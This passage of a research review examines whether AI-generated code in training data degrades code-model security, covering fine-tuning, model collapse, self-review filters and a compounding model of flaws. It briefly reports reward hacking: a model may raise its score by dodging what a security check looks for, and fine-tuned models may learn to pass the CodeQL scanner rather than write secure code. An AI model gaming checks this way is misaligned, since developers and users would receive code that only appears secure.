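Developers can also leave the corpus as it is and later train the model to write more secure code. One method is to fine-tune it on secure examples, but these are hard to find in real projects. According to Li and colleagues, a search of 145 million commits for an earlier system, SafeCoder, yielded 465 usable security fixes. Li and colleagues therefore generated their own examples. In addition to the 856 pairs, they collected 15,600 secure snippets that had passed both scanners.

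Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The share of output in which the scanner CodeQL found no vulnerability rose by 28.5% on average. CodeQL had also helped to select the training data, so the models may partly have learned to pass that scanner's checks. A second benchmark avoids this problem by running the code to test whether it is both secure and correct. Li and colleagues report that Code Llama's score on this benchmark rose by 157.3% and Mistral's by 46.4%.

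*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with three ways of wording the prompt, using five models and four programming languages. Fine-tuning removed the most weaknesses. All the methods eliminated SQL injection, but they were less effective at fixing missing input checks and missing limits on how often a user can make a request. Some repairs also introduced new weaknesses, often in code the model had added to clean the input.

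Reinforcement learning is another option. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers already use test results as the score when they want code that works, and they could add a security check. The check would need to be hard to fool, because a model can raise its score by avoiding whatever the check looks for without writing more secure code in general.

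This later training could offset the effects of a lower-quality corpus, so more insecure code in public repositories need not make products less secure. But the correction may not be permanent. The experiment with online comments suggests that a company that adapts a model for an unrelated purpose could make the model's code less secure without noticing.

### What developers disclose

The Stack v2 is open enough for outsiders to audit. Its makers publish file fingerprints and describe how they removed near-duplicates and filtered the rest. Jahanshahi and Mockus needed this information to find the CVEs. DeepSeek has disclosed less about DeepSeek-Coder. It gives the size of the pretraining corpus, the number of programming languages and the share of code (87%), and says it curated the material carefully. But Improta and colleagues could not get the corpus, so they could not tell whether the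 original model's flaws came from its data.

The training sets of commercial tools such as GitHub Copilot are not public either. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, recommends that developers audit their corpora and remove code with known vulnerabilities. Some companies may already do this, but outsiders cannot tell from security tests of the finished model, because a good score could come from a clean corpus, later training, or both.

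## Repeated training on generated code

The experiments on insecure training data each covered a single round of training. The loop that CSET described runs for many rounds, with each model learning partly from code that earlier models wrote. Researchers have studied such repetition mainly with text and images, under the name model collapse. Two studies used code, but neither measured security.

### How model collapse works

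Systematic research on the problem began with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They found that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects in later models.

The loss of rare techniques starts with sampling. Suppose one in every 1,000 functions in a human-written corpus uses a rare technique, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 functions to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of those functions uses the technique. If none does, a successor trained only on them cannot learn it, and neither can any later model unless somebody adds human code again. A technique that remains after the first round can be lost the same way in the next.

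*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists two further sources of error: a model may be unable to represent its training data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model. Many systems also favor likely continuations when generating text, so even a perfect model would produce common patterns too often and rare ones not often enough.

Repeated training on generated code does not necessarily make code less secure. Xie and Hu describe a result for training loops with no human data, in which the model eventually produces only one outcome, and the chance that a given outcome is the one that remains equals its original share. If 6% of the solutions to a task are insecure at the start, such a loop has a 6% chance of ending with only insecure solutions and a 94% chance of ending with only secure ones.

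A preference for common patterns would favor whichever version of the code, secure or insecure, was already more common. In Veracode's tests, models usually avoided SQL injection but rarely avoided log injection. Collapse might therefore make SQL injection rarer and log injection almost universal. This is an inference from the mechanism, and the experiments with code did not test it.

### Replacing human data or adding to it

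In the example above, model output replaces the human code in every round. In public repositories, most old code stays online while new code arrives. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared the two arrangements, defining collapse as test error that grows without limit. Collapse occurred when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when models trained on the original human data together with all the synthetic data produced so far. If each round adds as much synthetic data as there was human data at the start, the human share falls to 20% after four rounds, but all the human examples remain in the training data.

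Later work has narrowed this result without overturning it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulation still leaves the final model worse than one trained purely on human data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of human data approaches zero, provided each round has enough samples. It also constructs cases, which it calls artificial, where the assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

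Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) reviewed 28 prominent papers and found at least eight definitions, some of which conflict. In some papers, collapse means that errors grow without limit, and in others that variety shrinks toward zero. In others still, it means only that additional data improves the model less than it should, so a model can collapse in this sense and still be useful.

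The definitions help explain why the reported thresholds differ so much. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse, and larger models or datasets did not reliably prevent it. In *FORTIFAI*'s own text experiments, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data at each stage, and the researchers then added a fixed amount of new human text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages, and the researchers could not reliably observe collapse with fewer stages.

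That design is closer to reality than a loop without human data, but it is still harsher than the code ecosystem because developers don't rewrite every old repository each time a new model comes out. The design also trains a single model on its own output, whereas public code comes from people and many competing models.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. In its analysis, a model trained only on synthetic data can remain stable if the model that produced the data has stable sources of its own. Collapse spreads from models that have no stable source. For code, this suggests that a continued supply of human-written code somewhere in the network could protect models that are rarely trained on it directly, though the result concerns statistical accuracy and not security.

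The research gives little reason to expect general collapse from today's mixture of human and AI-written code. But a model that avoids collapse can still write insecure code. The human-written examples that stabilize it include insecure code, and one type of flaw could become more common even if the model kept all its skill and variety.

### Two experiments with code

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, adapted the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues to Python. They fine-tuned a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with half a billion parameters, on 50,000 code samples. The model then wrote a dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They continued for ten model generations, replacing all the data each time.

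Evertz and colleagues measured the perplexity of the output, or how unexpected the code was to the model that had been fine-tuned on the original samples. Both the average and the spread rose over the generations, so the later models were writing code that looked less and less like the code at the start. However, perplexity does not measure whether code is correct or secure. They suggest that degraded models might introduce subtle bugs or vulnerabilities, but they did not test the programs for either, and they present their case studies as illustrations.

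*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested whether models could still solve programming problems after repeated training on their own code. The researchers put four small models through five rounds. In each round, the current version of each model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those.

They compared several filters. A compile check accepted any program that Python could parse. Another external check rejected code that was very short or repetitive. For self-scoring, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter it scored highest. It scored them either by how predictable the code was to it or by how much more probability it gave to the label "good" than to "bad". The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises with automatic tests.

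| Model | Before | No filter | Compile check | Better of the two self-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended well below its starting score under every filter. Qwen2.5-Coder began as the strongest and, without a filter, finished as the weakest.

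The compile check worked as intended. In a sample of programs from unfiltered training, the share that ran, or stopped only because a library was missing, fell from 55.4% after the first round to 34.6% after the fifth. With the compile check, the share was still 89.4% after ten rounds. But the models kept getting worse at the exercises, because a program can run without solving the exercise. A security scan used as a filter would have the same limitation, since it can only preserve the properties it checks.

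It is unclear how much of the decline came from repetition. The first unfiltered round accounted for about four-fifths of SantaCoder's total decline, nearly two-thirds of StarCoder2's, and one-third of Qwen2.5-Coder's. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of 5,000 programs could damage a model even if people wrote them. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to train the same models for the same number of steps on human-written code, which their comparisons do not include.

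Adding 5% fresh, verified code to a filtered loop did not help. The model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% for the filtered loop without the addition and 36% for a loop with no filter. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory, in which fresh data helps, and may mostly reflect noise in the experiment.

### When a model reviews its own code

Song and colleagues argue that a filter should be independent of the model whose code it checks. Their reasoning starts from a formula for what a filter does to the training data. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and *r*(*c*) the probability that the review accepts it. The share of program *c* in the accepted code is then

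*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the share of all the model's code that the review accepts. Suppose the review gives every program the model writes the same chance of acceptance. Then *r*(*c*) and *Z* are the same number and cancel out, leaving *q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*). The next model trains on the same mixture that it would have seen with no review.

For example, suppose that 30% of a model's programs are flawed. If a reviewer accepts 90% of both good and flawed programs, 30% of the accepted code is still flawed. If it accepts 90% of the good programs but only 30% of the flawed ones, the flawed share falls to 12.5%. However much code the reviewer rejects, the share falls only if it rejects flawed programs at a higher rate than good ones.

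A model that reviews its own code may drift toward the useless case, because language models tend to prefer text in their own style. As the model's output narrows, its preferences narrow too, and it may approve nearly everything it writes. But Song and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an AI reviewer's results can stray from an external reviewer's. If their chances of accepting any given program never differ by more than *ε*, and the external reviewer accepts at least a share *z* of the code, with *z* greater than *ε*, the training mixtures they produce differ by at most 2*ε*/(*z* − *ε*). An AI reviewer is therefore safe to use as long as it stays close to a sound external standard.

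The experiment gives only weak support for the warning about self-review. Self-scoring finished highest on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. It did worse on a second set of exercises, MBPP+, where Qwen2.5-Coder ended at 7.1% with its "good" or "bad" score and 12.7% with the compile check. But on MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no filter than with either the compile check or the better of their self-scores in the table.

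The comparison was also uneven because the self-scoring filter always kept only the top quarter of the programs, while the compile check rejected about one in ten of Qwen2.5-Coder's in the final round. The clearest case the proof covers is a filter that accepts everything, which the self-scoring filter could never do.

Small differences between the filters should not carry much weight either. Each published HumanEval+ score corresponds to solving a whole number of the test's 164 problems, which suggests that it was computed from one answer per problem, although the paper describes 200. If so, Qwen2.5-Coder solved only four more problems with the self-scoring filter than with the compile check. The additional runs reported as a robustness check used a single random seed.

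The argument about independence is still persuasive for security. A model that writes log injection flaws because it does not recognize them will probably also approve them. The static analysis tools that Li and colleagues used to check generated examples do not depend on the model's ability to recognize flaws, though they also miss some kinds of flaws.

Filtering may also miss influences that are not visible in the code. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model with a preference for owls generated data that had nothing to do with owls. A second model trained on that data acquired the same preference, even after researchers had filtered the data. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models, so it matters more to a company training on its own models' output than to scraped code in general. It is not yet known whether insecure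 habits can spread this way or last for several rounds of training.

### Security over several rounds

No published experiment appears to have retrained code models on their own output and tracked how much of their code was insecure. The closest work compares successive commercial or open releases. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) follows families of models and measures the gap between how often they write code that seems to work and how often that code also passes security tests. This can show whether security is keeping up with ability, but comparing releases cannot isolate the effect of AI-written training data.

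In studies of repeated prompting, a user asks a model to revise the same program again and again. This does not change the model's parameters, so these studies are not evidence about repeated training on generated code, although they are easy to mistake for it.

Syed (2025) reports one such experiment, in which GPT-4o revised ten C and Java programs under four prompting strategies, producing 400 versions. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five revisions without human review between them. This figure comes from the abstract, and the rest of the paper does not show how to derive it. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for this kind of decline in security. When a developer keeps asking for better features or performance, the model can lose track of security requirements from earlier in the conversation.

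Other instructions produce the opposite result. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five models criticized and revised their own code for security. The share of code with no detected flaw rose by 6 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1 in the third. Whether repeated revision makes code more or less secure probably depends a good deal on what the user asks for.

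Repeated prompting can still affect the training data of future models indirectly. If developers publish the revised programs, the insecure share of AI-written code in public repositories would rise or fall depending on how carefully the programs were revised.

### When flaws compound

A simple invented model shows what the loop would need in order to grow. Let *v* be the insecure share of a model's output and *h* the insecure share of human code. AI-written code makes up a share *a* of the training corpus, and a fraction *s* of the insecure AI-written code escapes review and filtering. Finally, *k* is the model's amplification: with *k* = 1 it reproduces flaws at the rate it saw them, and with *k* = 1.5 it produces half as many again. The next model's insecure share is

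*v*(next) = *k*[(1 − *a*)*h* + *a* × *s* × *v*].

The first term in the brackets is the contribution of human code, and the second is the contribution of AI-written code. Removing some of the insecure code also makes the corpus slightly smaller, which the formula leaves out.

If *h* = 6% and *k* = 1.5, a first model trained only on human code starts at 9%. The table shows the figures for its successors in three invented cases.

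| Round | *a* = 0.3, *s* = 1 | *a* = 0.8, *s* = 1 | *a* = 0.8, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 10.4% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 11.4% | 35.8% | 4.8% |
| Long run | 11.5% | No stable level | 4.5% |

In the first case, the models become somewhat less secure and then level off, because each round passes on only 45% of the previous increase (1.5 × 0.3 × 1). In the second, each round passes on 120%, so the increases grow. The increases cannot keep growing forever, because the insecure share cannot exceed 100%, so *k* would eventually have to fall. In the third, a filter that catches half of the insecure AI-written code reverses the trend. The share drops below the human rate because the filter applies only to AI-written code, which makes up most of the corpus. Allowing for the code that the filter removes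 from the corpus would raise the final figure only from 4.5% to about 4.7%.

Flaws compound when *k* × *a* × *s* is at least 1. Below that, *v* settles at a fixed level. A model that reproduces flaws at exactly the rate it saw them cannot cause compounding as long as some human code remains in the corpus. With no filtering and an AI share of 30%, close to the estimate by Daniotti and colleagues for new US Python functions in 2024, *k* would have to be at least 3.3 for flaws to compound. A whole corpus also contains older files, so its AI share would usually be lower than that of new code, which would raise the required *k*.

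There is very little evidence about *k*. The DeepSeek-Coder experiment by Improta and colleagues suggests a value a little below 1, and the much smaller poisoning experiments by Cotroneo and colleagues suggest a higher one.

An average can also hide compounding in one type of flaw. Scanners catch some types much more reliably than others, and models probably amplify some more than others, so *k* and *s* should have separate values for each type. The total might barely change if SQL injection became rarer while a flaw that scanners miss and models amplify kept spreading.
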